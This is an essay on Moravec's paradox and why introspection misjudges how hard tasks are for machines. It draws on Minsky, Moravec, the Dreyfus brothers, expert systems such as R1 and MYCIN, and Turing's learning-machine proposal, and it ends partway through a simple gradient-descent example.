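# Why human intuitions about intelligence mislead us about what AI can do

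## How people judge the difficulty of thinking, and where the judgement can fail

People usually judge how hard a mental task is by how hard it feels, and many judge tasks for computers the same way, which often misleads them. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, while almost anyone can find every cat in a photograph without noticing any effort. Yet computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s, and programs that mark out objects in a picture did not match people until the 2010s (Erdil 2024, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*).

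If anything, the earlier date is too late. The Computer History Museum dates the public unveiling of ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to 15 February 1946. According to *Communications of the ACM*, the machine multiplied two ten-digit numbers in about 2.8 thousandths of a second. Machines could not reliably pick out the cats until more than six decades later.

### From how a task feels to what a machine can do

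People commonly assume that if a task feels easy, it needs little computation, so a machine will soon be able to do it. They likewise expect tasks that feel hard to need a lot of computation and to take longer to automate.

Experts also judge the difficulty of a task by how hard it feels. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists the belief that tasks easy for people are easy for AI, and hard ones hard, as one of four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. Mitchell gives the example of Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on data), who suggested in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person "less than one second of thought". Ng may have based this rule on neural networks' success at recognising objects rather than on how easy such tasks feel. But as a general principle, it rests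 on the doubtful assumption that a second of thought is a small amount of thought.

Misjudgements about the difficulty of thinking begin with introspection, the observation of one's own mental processes. Through introspection, people can observe the results of seeing or speaking but very little of the work involved. Hidden processing is the mental work that produces thoughts and actions but that the thinker cannot observe. Experiments are needed to determine how much of thinking is hidden processing, but engineers encountered it early, when they tried to write some of it down.

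*Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (Minsky, 1986), describes one such attempt. In the late 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted a robot with a mechanical hand and a television camera to build things out of children's blocks. It took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. Some programs found the edges of the blocks, and others recognised the hand so that the robot would not confuse it with the things it was handling. When the camera programs worked badly, the team added programs that checked by touch whether a block was where it appeared to be. Others planned the moves and checked that each one had worked. The robot even needed a rule against taking blocks from the tower it was building to use in that same tower, which to a person is common sense. Minsky concluded that "in general,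 we're least aware of what our minds do best."

Some arithmetic gives an idea of the scale. Long multiplication of two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit products and about as many additions, a couple of hundred small steps in all. For vision, Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, starts from the retina, which has about a million effective pixels. Roughly ten times a second, at each of them, dozens of neurons assess whether a still or moving edge is there. An efficient vision program needs over 100 calculations to make a similar assessment. That comes to

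1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1,000,000,000

calculations a second, and this only finds edges. The ten billion neurons of the visual cortex have still to work out what the edges belong to. So the task that feels impossible takes a few hundred steps, and the one that feels like nothing takes a billion a second just to get started.

Moravec scales up from the retina to estimate that the whole brain performs about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) calculations per second. Erdil instead counts about 10¹⁴ synapses, each firing between 1 and 100 times a second, and gets 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶. Both are rough estimates of the computation needed to imitate the brain at a particular level of detail. Moravec concedes that a program that reached the same results by a different route might need much less. Even so, the estimates are enough to show that we can't judge how much computation a task takes by how hard it feels, because we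 have no sense of numbers this large when we look at a cat.

Erdil speculates that people may judge a task's difficulty less by how much effort it seems to take than by how far the best performers are ahead of the typical one. Chess and research mathematics look hard because a few people are far better at them than everyone else, while seeing and walking look easy because nearly everyone does them about equally well. If this is right, everyday judgements of difficulty reflect differences between people and don't indicate how much computation a skill needs when everyone has it.

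Even if people knew exactly how much work their brains were doing, they could not safely infer how much work a machine would need, because a computer has different parts from a brain and need not do the work in the same way. Papert (1968) made this point in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* against Dreyfus, a philosopher who had argued that AI was close to its limits. Papert thought it arrogant to suppose that our impression of how our minds operate shows how a machine must operate to get the same result. He added that this impression does not even reveal much about the brain. For example, a person looking at a clear blue sky sees no sign of the separate cells in the retina.

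People find arithmetic hard for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic itself. On Moravec's account, a clerk adding figures is using a brain that evolved to stay alert to its surroundings, and has to shut out the smell of the ink, the noise down the hall and worries about the family. The sum itself uses only a tiny part of the brain's activity. One missed digit also spoils the whole calculation, whereas a gatherer who drops a berry loses only that berry. A calculating machine has no distractions to shut out. Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator needed only a few cogwheels to add numbers better and faster than a person.

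Machines can also succeed by processing far more than a person could. IBM's Deep Blue beat the top human chess player in 1997, partly by searching through more possible moves than any person could. Erdil points out that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately. People can't judge whether a computer can do this by how demanding it would be for them.

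A task that needs little computation can still be hard for machines if nobody can say how to do it. Such tasks depend on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully state, such as how to recognise a face. In the 1980s companies invested in expert systems, programs that followed rules written by human specialists. These systems proved brittle, and Mitchell argues that this was because the specialists relied on subconscious knowledge that they had not put into the rules. Deep learning avoids part of this problem because a network can learn to recognise faces from examples, without anyone having to state the rules.

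Reflecting on how it feels to recognise a cat could not have shown anyone when AI would be able to do it, because the timing depended on hardware. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, dates the breakthrough in object recognition to about 2012 or 2013, although researchers had largely worked out the scientific ideas in the 1980s. The method needed graphics processors, which researchers had only recently thought of using for AI.

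### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about intuition and AI tend to shift between three questions: how complex human intelligence is, how hard it is to build an artificial one, and what a given system can do today. A person can be badly wrong about one and right about another.

Human vision is far more complicated than it feels, but that does not mean engineers must understand and reproduce every complication to build a machine that sees. Erdil argues that the genome holds far too little information to specify the strengths of the brain's connections, so most of them must be learned during life. If training can supply the detail in a machine as well, then someone who underestimates the complexity of vision may not underestimate the work of building such a machine by as much. How far this argument holds is one of the main points in dispute.

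People just as often misjudge what AI could do by looking at what present systems do, and they err in both directions. In a polemical memo, Papert accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one program as proof that no program could succeed, and of judging all digital computers by the small machines of their first decade. Dreyfus objected to the opposite error, which Mitchell discusses as the first-step fallacy, the assumption that any impressive program must be a step in continuous progress towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards the moon. Both objections seem logically right to me, whatever one thinks of the two men's forecasts. What a system does today is only weak evidence about what engineers can build, and connecting the two requires an argument.

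### Measuring difficulty

Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people, as measured by their error rate, the time they take or the training they need, rather than by how hard the task feels. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, use the error rate, which is the simplest of these measures. They gave people 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test and defined the difficulty of each problem as the share of people who got it wrong, so a problem that three people in ten miss has a difficulty of 30%.

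Machine difficulty is how hard a task is for AI, measured by a system's failure rate or by how long the field took to solve it. The two measures can give different results. The field took many years to get programs to find cats in photographs, but a good modern program rarely fails at it. A failure rate also applies only to one system at one date, whereas human error rates on the same test change slowly. Anyone who says a task is "hard for AI" therefore has to specify which system, when, and by which measure.

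Comparing a task's difficulty for people with its difficulty for AI is also a problem. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on people working alongside AI and found that researchers had estimated difficulty separately for the people and the AI. A fair comparison has to give both the same starting conditions, which is hard when, for example, a person judging a photograph has decades of experience and a program has been trained on millions of labelled pictures.

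### Moravec's paradox, in 1988 and now

The best-known statement of the mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for computers comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, in a passage reprinted in *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024). Moravec observed that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence-test problems or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed the difference to evolution, arguing that perception and movement are ancient and highly refined, while abstract thought is recent.

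The observation came from laboratory experience in the early 1970s, when groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. As Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991), the programs that only reasoned performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

People now usually use "Moravec's paradox" to mean a stronger claim than the original, that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and the reverse. Narayanan rejects this popular version. The psychologist Steven Pinker came close to it in *The Language Instinct* when he wrote that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard", a line Dreyfuss and Raux use as their epigraph. A related idea was circulating before Moravec's book. In a history of the field's intellectual disputes, Newell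 (1983) called it a "myth" that the higher reasoning functions were relatively easy to automate and the abilities people share with animals very difficult. He linked the myth to a split in the 1950s and 1960s between researchers who worked on problem-solving and those who worked on pattern recognition.

Moravec compared two groups of tasks and reported how machines were doing at them by 1988. The popular version of his observation covers every task at any date, and people use it to predict what AI will do next. It requires tasks that are harder for people to be easier for machines, whereas the everyday inference requires human and machine difficulty to rise together. Narayanan gives the examples of tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both people and computers, and predicting stock prices, which is hard for both. Either example counts against the popular version, but neither contradicts Moravec's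 observation, which is compatible with human and machine difficulty rising together, moving in opposite directions, or being unrelated across tasks in general.

Writers who agree that intuition misleads us about AI draw three different conclusions. Some, like Mitchell, infer that AI is harder to build than it looks, because so much of intelligence is hidden. Others infer that it is easier, because a learning process might supply the hidden part without anyone understanding it. Narayanan and others hold that how hard a task is for people is poor evidence, in either direction, of how hard it is for machines. These writers disagree about how much of thinking is hidden, whether builders have to understand that part, whether the tasks people find hard also tend to be hard for machines, and whether past forecasts expected too much of AI or too little.

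## The view that intelligence is harder to build than it looks

Few people who think AI is harder to build than it looks also think it is impossible. Minsky spent his career trying to build intelligent machines, and his 1982 essay, which makes much of the case for this view, mainly argues against people who thought computers would never think. The view is that people underestimate how much work it takes to build AI because they see so little of what their own minds do.

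In steps, and as far as possible in the words of those who hold it, the case is this:

1. People can observe only "what's near the surface of our minds", as Minsky wrote in *Why People Think Computers Can't*.
2. Below the surface there is a great deal going on. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, Minsky guessed that "thousands and, perhaps, millions of little processes" go into ordinary planning and anticipation.
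3. Because we are "largely unconscious of the complexity of our own thought processes", in Mitchell's words, we judge the whole job by the part we can see.
4. A machine with human abilities needs something that does the work of the hidden part. "Certain specific complexity is required", according to Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, and nobody can supply it just by making a program bigger.
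5. So building such a machine is a bigger job than people expect.

The conclusion that intelligence is harder to build than it looks follows more or less directly if engineers must design the complexity piece by piece, as Yudkowsky mostly pictured it in 2002, but it is much less certain if training can produce the detail.

### What it takes to stack blocks

A child can add a block to a tower in a couple of seconds, but Minsky and Papert's robot at MIT needed separate programs for seeing, moving and checking, and even choosing a block was complicated. Minsky extended the rule against taking blocks out of the tower to cover any object already serving an earlier goal. A program that follows this rule has to remember its earlier goals, know which objects serve them, and check before it reaches for anything. It also needs to know when to ignore the rule, since a sensible builder will take a tower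 apart to get the only block wide enough for the base. According to Minsky, no one knew exactly how people manage this. Children learn from experience where two goals are likely to conflict, and later they learn to plan around the conflict. They can never be sure a plan will work, so they also need ways to choose between uncertain plans. After several years on the project, Minsky still wondered whether a thousand small skills would be enough for a child to fill a pail with sand.

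The 1982 essay gives rough numbers for the comparison with adult thinking, using three programs that took on progressively more elementary tasks. James Slagle's 1961 program, which got an A on an MIT calculus exam, contained about 100 facts. Daniel Bobrow's, from about 1965, used a couple of hundred to solve some high-school algebra problems written in English. Terry Winograd's, from around 1970, needed about a thousand to stack and rearrange children's blocks and put them in boxes.

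A "fact" is an imprecise unit, and three programs are a small sample. But the figure for the blocks is, if anything, too low, because Winograd's program moved simulated blocks and never had to see or hold real ones.

Minsky thought that expert knowledge could often be stated quite briefly once somebody had discovered it. Galileo saw the need for calculus but could not invent it, and now any student can learn it. Common sense is more complicated because it uses many kinds of knowledge at once. Given the sentence "Pick up the block", one part of Winograd's program might tentatively label "pick" as a verb while another checked whether a hand can pick up a block. Each new kind of process may have to work with all the existing ones. Five kinds make 10 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so the work of coordinating them can grow much faster than the number of kinds. Minsky claimed only that expert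 thinking is "often" simpler than children's play, and added in a footnote that this is certainly not always true.

Minsky argued that people are unaware of so much mental activity because awareness would get in the way. In his theory, common sense includes a large collection of "censors", which people build up from their mistakes and which block bad ideas. Thousands of them work at the same time, and anyone who had to keep track of them would never get anything else done. A censor also has to stop an idea before the person has it, so there is nothing for the person to notice. Someone who makes a good decision may be able to explain the reasoning behind it, but cannot list the many bad options that never came to mind. The theory is plausible, but Minsky's essay includes no experiments to support it.

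Hidden processing can also make a task look harder than it is. In 1964 Minsky's student T. G. Evans finished a program that solved analogy problems about geometric figures, and some angry critics wrote papers against it. Minsky thought they could not explain how anyone reasons by analogy and had concluded that no mechanism could do it. People seem to assume that an ability they cannot explain is simple if everybody has it, but they are more likely to call it a gift that no machine could have if it impresses them. Someone who thinks that composing a symphony takes a mysterious gift will overestimate how hard AI is to build, and other people will underestimate it, because none of them can see the processing involved.

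### Old skills and new ones

Minsky's censors explain why people cannot watch themselves think, but not why the abilities they are best at are so much more elaborate than the ones they find hard. Moravec's explanation, in the passage from *Mind Children* that Gurevich and Blass reprint, starts with the evolution of the first many-celled animals about a billion years ago. These animals competed for space, food and mates, and the winner was often the one that could most quickly find the right action from inconclusive sensory information. Their descendants, including people, therefore have large, highly refined and mostly unconscious systems for perceiving and moving. Moravec guessed that abstract thought is less than 100,000 years old, which is less than a ten-thousandth of that time.

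How hard it is to build a machine that is "as good as a person" depends on how good people are at the task. Moravec called people "prodigious olympians" at perception and movement, so a robot has to be extremely good at these to match them. People are closer to beginners at arithmetic, and a fairly simple machine can overtake them. William Shanks spent years calculating pi to 707 decimal places by hand and finished in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months.

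Moravec also made a stronger claim, that reasoning is effective only because this older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. This claim needs different evidence, because a sense of balance could be extremely hard to copy and still be no use for algebra. If reasoning does depend on such knowledge, a program without a body should reason badly about anything outside a narrow subject.

Gurevich and Blass tried a small test of this on 29 April 2024. They told Google's Gemini that they had put two animals of one kind and three of another into a closed space, and asked how many there would be. Gemini answered five. It gave the same answer when they asked how many there would be about a month later, although by then some of the animals might have eaten the others, died or had young. Gemini did better when they tried again in early May, but still showed some gaps. Because it improved within weeks,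 its earlier failure is weak evidence that a machine needs a body.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has a version of the argument that relies on childhood instead of evolution. In an interview that Gurevich and Blass quote, LeCun estimates that a large language model (a program trained to predict text) learns from about 10¹³ word fragments of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about 10¹⁵ bytes have reached the child's visual cortex. That is

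10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹³) = 50

times as much data. LeCun infers that most of what people know comes from observing the world and interacting with it, and relatively little from language. The step from bytes to knowledge seems weak. What a child sees at one moment is nearly the same as what it saw a moment before, so most of those bytes repeat each other. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of them and still acquire common sense.

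In Gurevich and Blass's article, which is written as a dialogue, the student does not accept Moravec's remark that abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult". The student has a point, because although long multiplication takes little computation, some other abstract problems take a great deal. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves to choose from, so the next ten moves, five by each side, can go in about 30¹⁰ ways, or 590 trillion. The search for a long mathematical proof can grow in the same way. Moravec's explanation fits the kinds of reasoning that early programs did well, but it would take data on many tasks to show whether abilities that evolved earlier are harder to automate in general.

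### The machinery everyone shares

Minsky claimed that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation has most of the mental power of the greatest thinkers. Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave a genetic argument for a similar view. His argument concerns complex adaptations, which are organs or abilities that need several genes working together.

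Yudkowsky's example is an eye in a simplified world, where one gene makes the retina and others make the lens, the cornea, the iris and the optic nerve. Suppose that each gene is present in 20% of the population, independently of the others. The chance that a given individual has all five is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or 1 in 3,125.

In that population a gene for a lens would almost never help its carrier, because the rest of the eye would be missing. Natural selection can favour the lens only where the parts it depends on are already common. Once they are, the lens spreads, and then a part that depends on the lens can spread too. If each of the five genes reached 99%, about 95% of the population would have a complete eye. Complex adaptations therefore end up in nearly every member of a species, and Yudkowsky argued that the same must be true of the complex machinery of the mind.

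The remaining differences between people are comparatively slight, but people notice them because they compete over them and recognise each other by them. In everyday talk, "intelligence" means whatever makes one person a bit cleverer than another, but someone who wants to build an intelligent machine has to supply what separates a person from an amoeba. This fits Erdil's suggestion that people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else.

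The calculation shows that people share their complex genetic machinery, but not how much of the mind is genetic machinery. If most of the brain's connections form through learning, as Erdil argues, people may see in similar ways partly because they learned from similar surroundings, and a machine might learn from those surroundings too.

Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's disappointing history on "physics envy", the search for a single simple process that would explain all of intelligence, as a few equations explain many physical events. Researchers would decide that the brain's secret was parallelism, or deduction, and build a system with only that feature. Early neural network enthusiasts boasted that their programs had the same parallel architecture as the human brain, but Yudkowsky replied that they could at most have claimed the architecture of an earthworm's brain.

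The habit also led researchers to discard useful methods. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could modify its own rules of thumb, and its reported results were unusually good, though perhaps a little exaggerated. Yet later programs rarely reused its methods, and apparently even Lenat's next project did not. Yudkowsky thought the field had treated EURISKO as a failed theory of intelligence when it should have kept it as a useful part. He proposed instead the rule that the problem is "always harder and deeper than it looks", even after allowing for the rule.

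Despite these difficulties, Yudkowsky was not pessimistic about AI in the long run. Natural selection can add a part only if it is useful straight away, while human designers can plan several parts together. They could start with a crude but complete mind, which might then help build the rest.

The charge of physics envy only partly fits large language models. Gurevich and Blass describe such a model as basically two files, a huge data file that reflects what the model learned in training and an algorithm that is typically short. The algorithm is close to the kind of general method that Yudkowsky thought would not be enough. The data file contains much of the specific complexity he thought essential, but no one designed that complexity. Yudkowsky did allow that neural networks could learn any sufficiently smooth problem given enough computing power, and computing power has grown enormously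 since 2002.

### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

People also pick up tacit knowledge by learning, so evolution is not the only source of hidden processing. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described such knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), writing that "we can know more than we can tell". Children, for example, speak their first language without studying its grammar.

Hubert Dreyfus based an attack on AI on a similar observation. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, he argued that people process information in ways that programs did not. A chess player's background awareness of the whole board draws attention to the part that matters, whereas a program has to search using rules of thumb. People can tell what is essential in a problem, while a program can only try one thing after another. People also tolerate ambiguity, and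 use context to settle a word's meaning without going through all the possible meanings.

Automatic translation was one of Dreyfus's main examples. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954 and expected good translations soon afterwards. Ten years later, after spending about $16 million of government money, they still could not produce them. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who reviewed the field, concluded that its researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones.

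Dreyfus went on to argue that some kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the brain was the only existing example. This was too strong, because a chess program beat Dreyfus within a few years of the paper, and chess programs eventually became better than any person by doing much more of the searching that he thought inferior.

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later offered a theory of why experts cannot explain how they do what they do. Their paper *From Socrates to Expert Systems* describes five stages of learning a skill. A new driver follows rules, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour. With practice, the driver starts to go by the sound of the engine, which words cannot adequately describe. The driver then learns to plan a trip and decide what matters on it. Later, the driver sees what matters without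 having to decide, but still has to work out what to do. An expert driver slows down on an exit ramp without deciding anything.

Stuart Dreyfus tested the idea on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan had to add numbers he heard at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own over a series of games. The brothers concluded that Kaplan recognised positions, much as a politician recognises faces while thinking about something else. The experiment, which had only one subject, shows that expert play is possible without conscious analysis, but it can't show whether Kaplan's brain was applying rules unconsciously.

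Edward Feigenbaum led much of the work on expert systems, the rule-following programs that companies invested in during the 1980s. When he suggested a rule that an expert seemed to be using, the expert would agree, then add that anyone who had seen enough cases would know the rule was not really true. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge threatened to become "ten thousand special cases". He believed that experts had once learned rules and no longer had conscious access to them, just as adults tie their shoes without thinking of the steps. The Dreyfus brothers believed that expertise consisted of those special cases. They argued that an expert who has to state rules falls back on the ones beginners learn, so a program that uses them will be competent at best.

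More patient interviewing of experts should produce better programs if Feigenbaum was right, but should stop helping beyond a certain point if the Dreyfus brothers were. Arthur Samuel, who had worked on a checkers program since 1947, kept bringing in strong players for advice and feared diminishing returns, which seems to support the brothers' view. But engineers who worked intensively with one lung specialist extracted 55 rules for interpreting breathing tests that no medical textbook of the time contained, so some unwritten knowledge can be put into words with enough effort.

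### An expert system at work

McDermott's expert system R1, also known as XCON, did well for years. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX-11 machines in many combinations of parts, and someone had to make sure that each order would produce a working computer. A typical system had about 90 components, according to McDermott's *The Formative Years*. R1 took a customer's order, worked out what DEC had to add or substitute, and then drew diagrams of where the components went and how they were related.

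*Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university course page, outlines R1's method. R1 kept a description of the unfinished computer in a working memory. Its knowledge consisted of rules that each paired a condition with an action. One rule might add a cable whenever two parts needed one and the order did not include it. The program found a rule whose condition matched the description and carried out its action. This changed the description so other rules applied, and the program repeated the process until the specification was complete.

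DEC had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. The version of R1 it received in 1980 had about 750 rules and could configure many of the orders. By 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, and by one estimate it was saving DEC $25 million a year. If the accuracy figure refers to whole orders, R1 got between 1,600 and 4,000 of them wrong.

R1 was hard to maintain because specially trained people had to keep correcting and extending its knowledge, so DEC could not simply take it over from the university and leave it running. It eventually needed an expensive rewrite to stay in operation. Still, the experts were able to state enough rules to make R1 valuable, perhaps because engineers had designed the VAX and knew its constraints explicitly. Nobody designed the human face, and nobody has a similarly explicit account of how to recognise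 one.

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, shows what can be lost when an expert's knowledge is turned into rules. Its developers hoped that rules would be enough for expert-level advice, and on the whole they judged that they were. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter from a book about the project, calls the transfer of expertise from people or textbooks into a program "knowledge acquisition", and says the developers first encountered this problem in about 1970.

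MYCIN's rules linked observations to diagnoses. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that these links rest on a deeper understanding of diseases, and that the rules left out both this understanding and the strategy for working through a case. These omissions made the program harder for other people to understand and modify. A retrospective chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, adds that forcing all knowledge into rules and tables limited what the developers could express. Doctors could therefore have stated at least some of the knowledge MYCIN lacked, if the program had allowed it.

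Mitchell attributes the failure of expert systems to specialists' reliance on subconscious knowledge, but this is only a partial explanation. It works best for tasks that need common sense. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accept that programs like MYCIN were impressive in their narrow areas, and point out that the programs' builders had chosen areas that didn't depend on everyday common sense.

### Learning from examples

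In a 2014 paper, the economist David Autor used the same idea, that people do many things without being able to say how, to explain which work computers had taken over. He called it "Polanyi's paradox". Employers could automate routine clerical and production work because someone could write down the steps. They could not automate jobs that need persuasion, creativity and judgement, or jobs that need people to recognise things by sight and adapt to new surroundings. Jobs of these kinds are common at the top and bottom of the pay scale, while much routine work is in the middle. This helps to explain why employment grew in high-paid and low-paid jobs but declined in the middle.

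One reply is that programmers no longer have to write down the steps, because a system can learn from examples. AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, learned partly from records of earlier games. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, had already conceded that a neural network can acquire a skill without anybody having a theory of it. But they doubted that it would apply the skill to new cases as a person would. A network has so many adjustable numbers that even tens of thousands of examples do not determine them all. Two networks can give the same answers on every training example and completely different answers on the next case, just as many different curves can pass through the same few points.

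The brothers illustrated this with a story they called a legend. In it, the army trained a network to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of woods without them. The network did well on pictures left out of its training, but then failed completely on a new set. Someone eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks had been taken in sunshine and those without tanks under cloud, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

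Whether or not the tank story happened, modern systems have the same weakness. Mitchell describes it as shortcut learning, in which a network picks up an incidental pattern that gives the right answers on its training data. But the brothers also thought that a network would need the size, architecture and even the socialisation of a human brain before it generalised as people do. Today's language models share little of this beyond having learned from human writing, yet they handle a very wide range of new questions sensibly.

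The reply therefore shows that a machine can follow rules nobody has stated, but it is less convincing where examples are scarce. Millions of people post labelled photographs and written explanations online, but hardly anyone records how hard their fingertips press while tying a shoe.

### Easy things and hard things

Mitchell calls it a fallacy to assume that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard", and applies this criticism to Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, among others. Simon said that "everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level", about the time a person takes to recognise their mother. Mitchell takes Simon to mean that researchers can ignore unconscious perception. She sees the same assumption in most of the work on symbolic AI, which studied reasoning about things that some other process had already perceived. On Moravec's figures for vision,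 finding edges alone would take 100 million calculations in those 100 milliseconds, and the whole brain would perform about 10 trillion.

Simon's view was not unreasonable as a plan for research. A chess program does not need to see the board, because someone can type in the moves. But it is a mistake to infer that perception will be a small addition at the end. Perception caused much of the trouble with the MIT robot.

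Andrew Ng's one-second rule, which Mitchell sees as an echo of Simon, has held up better as a forecast than this criticism suggests. Deep learning has since automated many one-second tasks, including recognising objects and transcribing speech. A task that takes a person one second can involve a huge amount of processing and still be easy to automate if there are plenty of examples to learn from.

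Mitchell also criticizes DeepMind researchers for describing Go as one of "the most challenging of domains". Mitchell replies that Go is challenging for people, and cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who pointed out that charades would be much harder for a machine. Charades requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking, yet families can play it for fun.

Mitchell's examples, from mid-2021, are already dated. Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and chatbots now do it fluently. Translation has moved even further. Dreyfus called it AI's most unequivocal failure in 1965, but by 2021 Mitchell listed translating between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy. Human brains hardly changed in that time, so even if people really are unaware of how much work a conversation takes, lists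 of what is hard for AI depend heavily on when someone writes them.

### Hidden abilities and neglected research

The researcher Cameron Berg argued that scientists may neglect mental abilities they cannot easily observe in themselves, because they often choose what to study by what seems important in their own experience. Berg called this the "dark side of cognition" hypothesis.

Berg's clearest example is smell. People find smells hard to name, but smell affects their behaviour in ways they do not notice, such as making them sniff their own hands more after some handshakes. Google Scholar searches for "AI olfaction" and "computation olfaction" gave 26,100 and 29,400 results, while the same searches with "vision" gave 3 million and 2.7 million. Berg thought it very unlikely that vision was a hundred times as important to the mind as smell.

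Berg generalised from smell, social behaviour and physical skills to a division between descriptive cognition, which builds a picture of how the world is, and normative cognition, which decides what is worth doing. Berg argued that descriptive cognition cannot model normative cognition from the inside, so AI researchers would tend to leave values and goals out of their systems. As evidence, Berg cited an influential 2017 paper on building machines that learn and think like people. By Berg's count, at most three of its 23 sections dealt with anything normative.

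An experimental psychologist who commented on the hypothesis accepted that researchers may have neglected some mental processes because people are not conscious of them, but doubted that this explained the neglect of normative cognition. Early AI researchers had, if anything, concentrated on it too much, and some, such as John McCarthy, tried to represent thought as logic. Researchers later turned to learning from data because it succeeded where that approach had failed.

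Berg and the commenter seem to use "normative" differently. Berg meant valuing and choosing, while the commenter's example is formal reasoning, which follows different norms. But the commenter's historical explanation does not depend on the word. Vision is also a problem for Berg's hypothesis. It is the standard example of hidden processing, yet by Berg's own figures researchers have studied it a hundred times as much as smell. People have no access to how they see, but they can easily describe what they see, photograph it and check whether a program has got it right. Being able to do these things may do more to attract research than any insight into the process.

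## The view that intelligence is easier to build than it looks

Someone can agree with Minsky that most thinking is hidden and still conclude that AI is easier to build than it looks. The robot at MIT needed a program for each small skill because people had to think of each skill and write it down. If a machine can learn the skills, its builders only have to write the learning program, which may be short. They don't have to understand the hidden part of the mind, or even know what is in it.

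### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing set out an early version of this argument at the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Turing (1950) first considered writing the whole program by hand. He would have been surprised if playing the game well took more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, which was half of what he allowed for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would produce

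60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹

digits, roughly the right amount, provided they took no holidays and threw nothing away. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he wrote.

Turing proposed instead writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers would write the mechanism and the machine would learn the rest from teaching. He did not expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would see how well it learned, change it and try again, in a process similar to evolution by mutation and natural selection. This should be faster than evolution, because a person can work out why a machine is failing and choose a change that might help.

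Turing argued that reward and punishment alone would not be enough to teach the machine, because the pupil would receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child who had to discover a whole poem through yes-or-no questions, with a blow for every "no". Each letter could take up to five questions, and the child would end up very sore. He therefore wanted the teacher to use language as well. Large language models avoid this bottleneck because every word of their training text is a correct answer to check a prediction against, and LeCun puts the size of that text at ten trillion word fragments.

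Turing also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, and he did not see this as an obstacle to building a learning machine. In ordinary computing, by contrast, a programmer tries to keep a clear picture of what the machine is doing at every moment.

Turing left open whether the child machine should be as simple as possible or start with a complete system of logical inference. For several decades, much of the field worked on programs closer to the second kind.

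### The learner and the system it produces

Turing's proposal separates the learner, a procedure that people write, from the learned system, which the procedure produces when it runs on data. The learner can be simple even if the learned system is extremely complicated.

A tiny example shows how this works. Suppose a program has to multiply its input by some number *w*, and nobody has told it which number. It has one example to learn from: when the input is 2, the right answer is 6. It starts with *w* = 1, so it answers 2, which is 4 too low. Squaring the shortfall gives an error of 16. The program then works out how quickly the error changes as *w* changes, which is

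2 × (2*w* − 6) × 2 = −16.

The minus sign means that a larger *w* would reduce the error, so the program increases *w* by, say, a tenth of 16, to 2.6. It now answers 5.2. The next two steps take *w* to 2.92 and then 2.984, and further steps bring it closer to 3. The programmer wrote the rule for changing *w* without specifying that it should approach 3.

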